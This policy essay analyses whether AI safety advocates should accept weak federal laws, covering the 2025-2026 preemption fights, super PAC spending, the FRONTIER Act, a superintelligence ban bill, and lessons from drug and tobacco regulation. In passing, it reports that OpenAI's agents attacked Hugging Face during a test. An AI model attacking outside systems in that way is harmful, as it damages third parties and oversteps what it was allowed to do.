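Campaigners had already won one big fight by then. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls this a clear rejection, though he thinks the pressure to centralise authority persists. Leicht thought the coalition against the moratorium had been easy to assemble because the moratorium threatened every group's favourite law and offered nothing in return. If he is right, the vote is strong evidence about the odds of blocking a bad bill but very weak evidence about the odds of passing a good one.

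Republicans tried again on 20 November 2025, by seeking to add preemption to the annual defence bill (Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*). No such statute passed, so Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

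The order and what followed suggest how much can be lost by failing to compromise. The Justice Department and xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, and the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that federal rules already overrode laws like Colorado's.

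The loss was smaller for catastrophic risk. SB 53 took effect, New York finished its RAISE Act and Illinois passed a similar law, so more states had frontier AI laws a year after Leicht wrote than when Leicht was writing. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court to block one.

### A modest bill that failed anyway

The argument for compromise depends on a modest bill being much easier to pass than a strong one. Utah's HB 286 is evidence against this, because it was modest and still did not become law. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, asked for little more than California already required. Large frontier developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots would also have had to publish a plan to protect children, and whistleblowers would have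 gained a right to sue.

The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate, although Keith reports that Fiefia says he withdrew it.

A light rule can fail even when it costs companies almost nothing, because others can also block it. A White House that objects to any state regulation of AI may oppose a publication requirement as firmly as a ban on release. Campaigners may therefore weaken a bill to satisfy the industry without improving its chance of passing.

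The White House's opposition did not end Fiefia's career. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to bring HB 286 back. His win is weak evidence of how voters saw the bill, since many things affect a primary.

### What the super PACs achieved

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and some of the company's investors. A few months later, people who wanted stricter rules founded a rival network, Public First. Amodei gave it $1 million. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

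| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners among them | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future has a higher win rate than the other network, 85 per cent to 59, but many of the candidates it backed were in safe seats and would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

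The most expensive contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost. This is the best evidence for Leicht's prediction about money, because Bores was a prominent author of safety legislation and the industry attacked him. We can't tell how many votes the attack changed, but it could still frighten other politicians.

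The attack also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, and the group's only named Democratic donor later broke with it. In November, its candidate Darline Graham lost the Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina after the group spent $4.1 million on her. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans AI super PACs backed also lost.

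*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. This is less damaging to the AI industry than it looks, because the count combines AI money with the crypto industry's much larger spending and so can't show how AI money alone performed.

Winning candidates did not always do what the donors wanted either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who publicly supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

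Leicht had partly foreseen this. A week after his first essay, he published a follow-up in which he predicted the election more accurately. He warned the industry's side that the crypto super PAC had succeeded because few voters cared about crypto. On AI, he thought attacks could help a candidate who wanted to run against big tech, and might draw in money from the other side.

Congress did not shun safety advocates, despite the concern in the first essay that it would. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's help. In November, more than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

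### Where public attention went

By autumn, AI was one of the main issues in American politics. In September, 64 per cent of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing "too fast", the Associated Press reports. In a November exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring.

As Leicht expected, much of this concern was not about catastrophe. Voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, which people can oppose because of electricity bills without worrying about superintelligence. But concerns about data centres and catastrophe were less separate than he thought. William Lawrence, a Democrat from Michigan, won a House seat by campaigning against a local data centre, and he also called for a pause in AI development.

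Leicht was more clearly wrong about warning shots. In October 2025, he saw no mechanism that would raise the political importance of frontier safety. Two events in 2026 raised it, though Congress has still passed nothing. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Trump officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI began to take them seriously when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities in April. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Two weeks later, Leicht himself said that the past few weeks had strengthened the case for federal evaluations by outside bodies.

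### The FRONTIER Act, from ceiling to floor

The main federal bill was at first close to the deal Leicht wanted. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft combined duties on frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state law.

The preemption would have overridden California's requirement that developers summarise their training data and part of a law on marking AI-generated content, according to a Roll Call story republished by ArcaMax. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which the draft did not distinguish from being preempted.

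Sacha Haworth, who runs a group that campaigns against big tech companies, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft. Bullock judged it "net-negative as written" because it would preempt state laws, which means c in the formula was below zero. A compromise like that is worth refusing even if there is no chance of a better one, unless refusing it would lead to something worse.

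A better one came seven weeks later. On 23 July, three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. Besides the yearly audits and licensed verifiers, it would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. The audits would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The verifiers could see a company's unredacted records at any time.

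Unlike SB 53, the bill would have a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for safety plans, so a company could not comply by promising almost nothing. Fines run up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

The largest potential cost is the emergency halt. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for 45 days after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for 90 days at a time after a full written finding. If a new OpenAI model added $7 billion a year to sales, the earlier guess used for delay costs, a 45-day suspension would cost about $860 million in sales. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, but the model would already be suspended. Anthropic's October draft would make the government go to a judge before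 suspending a model.

Lori Trahan reached this bill by compromising with a Republican colleague who wanted uniform national rules. That is different from asking the companies what they would accept, which is what people usually mean by an industry-friendly rule. *What They're Saying*, published by Trahan's office, includes praise from safety groups and policy researchers but none from a frontier developer. Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Leicht thought it "actually worth going for". The institute where Nat Purser works supported the bill but worried that it might override state laws before their federal replacements were ready.

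On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published an outline of a stronger version, but she has not released the full text. The changes in preemption across the three versions are the clearest sign of how the bargaining shifted.

| Version | What happens to state law | Political support |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion draft, June | Three-year preemption that covers frontier safety, training-data summaries and some content marking | Obernolte and Trahan |
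| H.R. 9925, July | No new state duties on developers in risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Six original sponsors from both parties; 11 cosponsors by mid-November |
| Trahan's outline, November | States may go further than the federal rules; weaker state laws give way | Trahan; Obernolte has not agreed |

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte.

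Whether she should depends on how much his support raises the bill's chance of passing. Suppose the July bill would cut risk by 2 and has a 30 per cent chance of becoming law, while the November version would cut it by 3. The July bill would then cut risk by 0.6 on average, so the November version is the better choice only if its chance of becoming law is above 20 per cent. Losing one Republican might not lower the chance that far, but losing the handful of Republican senators who would have followed him might lower it nearly to zero.

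### The bill to pause advanced AI

Sanders and Casar introduced a far more ambitious bill on 23 September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would do four things:

- ban superintelligence permanently;
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules;
- require the department's approval before anyone deploys an advanced system;
- punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

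The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The definition of superintelligence is also broad. It includes AI that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", according to Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and a court could decide that some models already on sale do that. The ban would then take products away from every leading company, making it about as costly as a safety rule can be.

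A few employees of those companies support the bill anyway. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

For someone who agrees with Scholz, s is very large. If the ban would cut risk by 50 and the FRONTIER Act would cut it by 1, fighting for the ban is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 2 per cent, or above about 6 per cent if defeat would increase risk by 2. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small for a bill in Congress, so the formula can't determine whether to fight. But it does show why people worried about extinction and people worried about a billion-dollar cyberattack can look at the same vote count and recommend opposite strategies.

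A legislator can sponsor the ban and also vote for the FRONTIER Act, so the formula applies only when working for one means giving up the other. That could happen if Democratic leaders had time to push only one AI bill, or if supporters of the ban voted against a weaker bill because they thought it would remove the pressure for a stronger one.

### The votes that are still missing

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They can therefore choose which bills get a vote, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Even if every Democrat supports a bill, at least four Republicans have to join them.

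A presidential veto would be much harder to overcome. Overriding one takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He might still sign a narrower bill, particularly one with Republican sponsors, but given that remark, the pause has almost no chance while he is president.

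Congress could attach AI rules to a bill that the president does not want to veto. Republicans tried this with preemption in 2025, and members of both parties are now trying it with limits on chip exports in the new defence bill. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats might also align their proposals with the White House's March framework, whose goals include protecting children and preventing rises in electricity costs. Another of its goals is a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast, so the president may well insist in return on the federal ceiling that Trahan has just removed.

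These obstacles support part of Leicht's third prediction. He said a partisan bill would probably fail even after a Democratic victory, and nothing has refuted that so far.

### The price of waiting

Advocates who ignored Ball's offer seem to have lost little. The federal duties he proposed for frontier developers largely repeated SB 53, which began to apply to the same companies in January 2026. In return, states would have given up new disclosure laws for three years, which might have prevented the Illinois law. The bill now before Congress includes audits, verifiers and a halt power, none of which Ball proposed.

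Their loss from not pursuing Leicht's version is harder to estimate. Light testing before release might have started in 2026, when there were many incidents, though it would not have covered the test during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But nobody with the power to deliver that deal had offered it. Two months after Leicht's essay, the president tried to get preemption by executive order and offered no safety rules in exchange. The deal probably had a small chance of passing, so the expected loss from not pursuing it was also small.

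The simple formula leaves out the delay before a stronger law takes effect. Suppose a compromise today would cut risk by 1 unit a year, while a stronger law would cut it by 3 units a year but could not start for eighteen months. Over ten years, the compromise would cut risk by 10 units and the stronger law by 25.5, so waiting makes sense only if the stronger law has at least about a 39 per cent chance of passing. If the dangerous period will last only three years, the totals are 3 and 4.5, and the required chance rises to about 67 per cent. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have more reason than others to settle early, unless they think the compromise would do nothing about it.

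One election can't show whether waiting was a good bet, even though the November result made it look wise. Few people in October 2025 could have counted on Democrats winning 56 Senate seats. If they had fallen short of a majority, waiting would have been just as sensible given what people knew at the time, but it would now look much worse. Events that nobody could have planned for may also have helped, such as the Mythos announcement and the attack on Hugging Face, which made the danger vivid.

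Waiting has not yet brought any benefit either. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee when the U.S. House record was last updated in September, and any bill that has not passed expires when this Congress ends in January. If a version with audits and a halt power becomes law in 2027, advocates will have gained a lot by holding out. If Trump vetoes it, they will have gone more than a year without federal rules and will have to bargain again, possibly for something close to what Obernolte already accepted in July.

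## Does a weak law make a stronger one more likely or less?

A weak law may also change the chance of passing a stronger one later, which can change whether a compromise is worth accepting. Suppose a weak law would cut catastrophic risk by 1 unit and a strong one by 10, and that without the weak law the strong one has a 30 per cent chance of passing eventually. Refusing the weak law then cuts risk by 0.3 × 10 = 3 units on average. Accepting it cuts risk by 1 unit immediately, and by another 9 if the strong law follows.

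| Chance of a strong law after the weak one passes | Average value of accepting the weak law | Compared with refusing (3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9 | worse |
| 20% | 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8 | slightly worse |
| 30% (no effect) | 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7 | better |
| 40% | 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.6 | much better |

The weak law breaks even if the chance of a stronger one is about 22 per cent. If it lowers the chance below that, it does more harm than good, even though it reduces the risk by itself.

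More generally, let c be the value of the weak law, s the value of the strong one and p the chance of the strong one without the weak one. Accepting the weak law is better as long as it lowers that chance by less than

c × (1 − p) / (s − c)

With the figures above, this comes to 0.7/9, or nearly 8 percentage points. If the weak law cuts risk by only 0.1, a drop of 0.7 points is enough to make that law harmful. If instead the strong law is a ban that would cut risk by 50, the limit is 1.4 points. So people who fear extinction, and who think only a ban would prevent it, have the most reason to worry about how a weak law affects later politics.

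Delay also strengthens the case for the weak law. Suppose the danger lasts ten years, the values above are yearly, and the strong law could not start until after the first five years. The weak law delivers 10 over the whole period, and the strong one would add 45 if it followed. Refusing the weak law is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15, so the break-even chance falls from 22 to 11 per cent.

Nobody can tell in advance whether a bill will change the chance of a later, stronger one by eight percentage points. It is easier to look for reasons the chance would rise or fall, and for provisions that would cause either.

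### Reasons for hope and for worry

A weak law can give officials the means to write a better one. An agency that receives safety plans needs people who can understand them, and those people can later identify what the plans leave out. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That money would pay for a lot of expertise that Congress now has to get from the companies.

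Weak laws can also expose dangers, sometimes through their own failures. When a California official said that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, it was clear what the legislature needed to fix. Once a state regulates frontier developers at all, the developers' lobbyists can no longer argue that it should not regulate them.

A weak law can also make a stronger one less likely. A legislator who has voted for an AI safety law can tell voters that the problem is solved, and companies can ask for time to see how the existing rules work before anyone adds more. Campaigners who spend two years on a weak bill have less time to work on a strong one. The most direct harm comes from a federal law that bars states from passing stricter laws of their own.

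Campaigners for a worldwide ban who also support light rules tend to think, without much confidence, that a weak law makes a stronger one more likely. A ban would need officials who know which companies can train advanced models, so a monitoring duty passed now would be useful later. But the campaigners can name weak laws that were followed by strong ones and weak laws that weren't, and even where a strong law followed, a change in public attitudes might have produced both. They therefore welcome weak bills but put most of their effort into strong ones. This approach works well for a bill like SB 53, which wasn't competing with anything stronger when it passed, so campaigners gave up almost nothing by endorsing it. It works less well for a federal bill that sets a ceiling on regulation.

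### AI Now's argument that weak regulation is as bad as none

The AI Now Institute's leaders think a weak law could make a stronger one less likely. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) responded to the newspaper article in which Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and called for a federal transparency standard. They welcomed his opposition and agreed that companies should have to disclose more, but they feared that Congress would next require some basic disclosures and stop states from demanding anything else. The industry would then look regulated while carrying on as before.

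Brennan and colleagues cite facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019, when campaigners wanted to ban police use of it, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and began to say they supported it. Washington state then passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that Brennan and colleagues describe as prescribing optional audits and consultation, far short of a ban. They also point out that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against SB 1047.

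Of the argument's two claims, the one about ceilings is much stronger. A ceiling can easily push the chance of a strong law below break-even, because it stops states from going further, and states have passed all the American laws on frontier AI so far. The November elections made that loss larger, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues.

There is less evidence for the claim that a weak law legitimises the industry and so reduces demand for a strong one. The year after Washington passed its facial recognition law, King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies from using the technology. SB 53 doesn't seem to have ended demand for further regulation either. In the year after it passed, Illinois adopted its own law and members of Congress introduced a bill with audits and a halt power. The attack on Hugging Face probably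 contributed more to the push for stronger rules than SB 53 did, but SB 53 evidently did not prevent that push.

AI Now also judges laws by a different standard. Its list of necessary measures includes testing before release, but also limits on the use of personal data and tougher antitrust enforcement. A law that did a fair amount about biological weapons but nothing about data would look weak by that standard.

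### The foot in the door

The foot-in-the-door effect is the idea in psychology that a small concession leads to a larger one. Freedman and Fraser (1966) tested it by asking Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in front of their homes. Seventy-six per cent of those who had first agreed to display a tiny sign on the same subject said yes, compared with 17 per cent of those who had received no earlier request.

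Later experiments found much weaker effects. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman et al., 1983) combined the results of fifteen years of experiments and concluded that the effect was weak at best. Nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect. Another meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of 0.17 between an earlier small request and later agreement, even under the best conditions. If half of all people agree, the agreement rate is about 17 percentage points higher among those who first received the small request.

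The same analysis found a slightly smaller effect, 0.15, for the opposite tactic of making a huge request and then retreating to a modest one. This tactic worked only when the modest request followed quickly. People who hope a bill to ban superintelligence will make the FRONTIER Act look reasonable are relying on a similar effect.

Burger (1999) gave a more favourable account in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, identifying several processes at work in these experiments. Someone who does a small favour may come to see themselves as helpful and agree to more, but may also resent the pressure. On this view, the results are mixed because the effect depends on which process is stronger.

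We can learn little about legislatures from these experiments. In the experiments, the person who grants the small request also decides on the large one, usually within days or weeks. A legislature loses members at every election, and those who remain are influenced by voters, donors and party leaders as well as by their self-image. Lobbyists also adjust their tactics between votes. And a person who accepts a small sign in the front garden is still free to accept a large one, whereas a ceiling would prohibit stronger state laws.

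### Drug law: stronger after each disaster

American drug law began weak and grew stronger. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 prohibited adulterated and mislabelled medicines, but it let companies sell a drug without testing whether it was safe. The officials who enforced the act began seeking a stronger law in 1933, but Congress did not pass one for five years.

In 1937 a company in Tennessee dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as "Elixir Sulfanilamide". More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

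The 1938 law still let companies sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within a set time. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, objected to thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, and kept asking its American distributor for more evidence. Thousands of children abroad were born with severe deformities because their mothers had taken it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been struggling to pass a bill that started as an attack on high drug prices. The thalidomide births revived the bill, and in 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to wait for the FDA's approval.

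Each weaker law helped bring about the stronger one that followed. It created an agency whose staff knew where the gaps were and had proposals ready when the public became alarmed. The 1938 law also gave Kelsey, an agency official, enough power to prevent an American disaster, which made the agency look worth strengthening. Neither the 1906 law nor the 1938 law guaranteed companies that the rules would not get tougher.

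But even in this favourable case, Congress took 32 years to move from requiring labels to requiring safety tests, and another 24 to require proof of effectiveness. Both times it acted only after a disaster. That pace offers little comfort to people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated that the 1962 law also reduced the number of new drugs by more than half and left consumers worse off. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. Congress kept the requirement anyway, and in 1992 it addressed the delays by charging drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers.

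### Cigarettes: a warning label that protected the companies

Cigarette law began with a weak rule that the industry found very useful. After the Surgeon General reported in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decided to require every advertisement and packet to warn that smoking could cause death. Several states were considering their own warnings.

Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act in 1965. From 1966 each packet had to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The Act prohibited any authority from requiring another health statement on the packet or, until July 1969, any warning in advertisements. Elizabeth Drew's 1965 article about the Act in *The Atlantic* was titled *The Quiet Victory of the Cigarette Lobby*.

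Federal law then developed in these steps:

- *1970.* Congress strengthened the label and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971. It also barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds, with no expiry date.
- *1984.* Congress replaced the single label with four rotating ones that named particular diseases.
- *1996.* The FDA claimed the power to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine.
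- *2000.* The Supreme Court rejected that claim by five votes to four. It reasoned partly that Congress had passed separate laws for tobacco, starting with the one on labels, and had not meant the FDA to regulate it.
- *2009.* The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act gave the FDA authority over tobacco products.

Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the 2009 Act. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from the biggest one. Philip Morris may well have gained an advantage, but the Act was much stronger than any law before it. It lets the FDA lower the nicotine in cigarettes, though not to zero, and it gives states back some control over where and when companies advertise.

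The ceiling explains at most part of the 44-year gap between the first label and the 2009 Act. A ceiling binds states and sometimes federal agencies, but Congress can change its own law whenever it has the votes. Tobacco companies had powerful allies in Congress, especially from states where farmers grew tobacco, and would have had them even without a preemption clause. Cigarettes also kill people slowly and one at a time, so no event like the 1937 poisonings forced a vote.

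The ceiling blocked other ways of putting pressure on the companies. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the federal law barred some lawsuits by smokers who claimed that cigarette advertisements after 1969 should have carried better warnings. In 2001 it used the same law to strike down Massachusetts's restrictions on cigarette advertising near schools. If states had been free to require stronger warnings, some would have done so in the 1960s, and the companies might then have wanted a tougher federal standard so that they could follow one rule nationwide.

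The 1965 Act's limit on state regulation was also narrow. States could still tax cigarettes, ban smoking indoors and sue over fraud, and they did all three. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 21 per cent in 2009, mostly because of measures that the Act didn't restrict.

The 1969 expiry date also helped. As it approached, the FTC revived its plan for warnings in advertisements, and the Federal Communications Commission proposed to ban cigarette commercials. Congress had to act because the agencies could have gone ahead if it did nothing, and it passed the broadcast ban. In return, the industry got a lasting limit on state advertising rules.

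A sudden AI disaster would resemble the poisonings of 1937 more than lung cancer, which is a reason to expect a stronger law to follow, as it did with drugs. But a federal law that barred states from passing stricter rules would leave them unable to respond if Congress ignored a warning incident. Both histories also involve harms that a country can survive and learn from, so they offer no guidance about a disaster that kills everyone.

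### Costly laws can shrink after they pass

Passing a strong law doesn't guarantee that it will last. A company that loses money under a law has a reason to attack it every year, while most voters stop thinking about it soon after it passes.

Colorado cut back its 2024 AI Act, which covers algorithmic discrimination, before the law's main duties took effect. Governor Jared Polis complained of its "complex compliance regime" when he signed it and soon formed a group to propose changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The legislature could not agree on amendments in 2025, so it moved the start date from February to June 2026.

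Legislators worried that regulation was driving businesses out of Colorado, and in February Palantir announced that it would move its headquarters from Denver to Miami, according to Colorado Politics' *Updated AI regulation bill clears Colorado House and Senate* (2026). The lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department followed in April, and Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcing the law, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026). Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May.

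The new law drops the risk assessments that the 2024 Act required. People will instead get notice that a company is using an automated system, an explanation if the decision goes against them, and a chance to correct their data and ask for a human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

The European Union retreated less far. An amending law postponed the AI Act's duties on many "high-risk" systems on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing now have until December 2027, and those built into products such as medical devices have until August 2028. The European Parliament had approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's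 *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

European governments said they wanted a more competitive economy and greater legal certainty, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The delay also had a practical reason, which was that many of the technical standards companies would have to meet were unfinished. White & Case advises clients that the delay does not materially reduce the work required.

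Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) treats both retreats as signs of the same concern about overregulation. Neither set of duties is mainly about catastrophic risk, and both fall on thousands of ordinary businesses, so they draw far more opposition than a law about a few frontier developers. But the same European package gave more power to the AI Office, which supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. The New York governor's softening of the RAISE Act is more direct evidence that a frontier law can be weakened after legislators approve it.

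The weak law looks better if a strong law might later be cut back. In the original calculation, accepting a weak law that lowered the chance of a strong one from 30 to 20 per cent was a mistake. But if a strong law has only an even chance of surviving intact, and otherwise shrinks to the size of the weak one, its average value falls from 10 to 5.5. Refusing the weak law is then worth 0.3 × 5.5 = 1.65, while accepting it is worth 1 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 1.9, so accepting it becomes the better choice.

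### Provisions that leave room for a stronger law

A federal floor does the most to keep a stronger law possible, because it lets states go further while Congress waits. Trahan's November outline of the FRONTIER Act would work this way, but it leaves open who decides whether a state law is "more protective", a question Broadband Breakfast raises. If a company can litigate that for years, a floor may hold back state laws almost as much as a ceiling.

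A floor also gives the industry less reason to make a deal, since companies could still face fifty sets of rules. Schruers, whose trade group speaks for many of them, said in Keith's report that the real question is whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not". Butler, the privacy advocate on his panel, thought Congress could provide one by matching the strongest state protections. That would give companies uniform rules, but most of them have so far refused to accept protections that strong.

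A law can also leave room for stronger rules by letting officials update them, as New York did with its office for frontier developers. But officials can use the same power to weaken the rules. Under the EU's amended AI Act, for instance, the European Commission can limit how the Act applies to products that other laws already cover. A legislature can guard against this by writing minimum requirements into the statute and letting officials only add to them.

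The Supreme Court's tobacco decision in 2000 suggests that an AI law should also include a clause preserving other agencies' existing powers. Otherwise a company might argue that by passing a weak law, Congress showed that it wanted nothing stronger. Keeping ordinary lawsuits available also matters, because they continued to put pressure on tobacco companies when Congress did not.

An expiry date works best when it applies only to the freeze on state laws. The June draft would have ended both the audits and the freeze after three years, so each side would have had something to lose if Congress failed to renew them. If only the freeze expired, the safety duties would stay in force, and companies would have to offer Congress something in return for a new freeze. But even a temporary freeze can do lasting damage. The 203 state legislators who opposed the draft warned that the industry would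 "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. A state that loses a case may not try to regulate AI again after the freeze ends.
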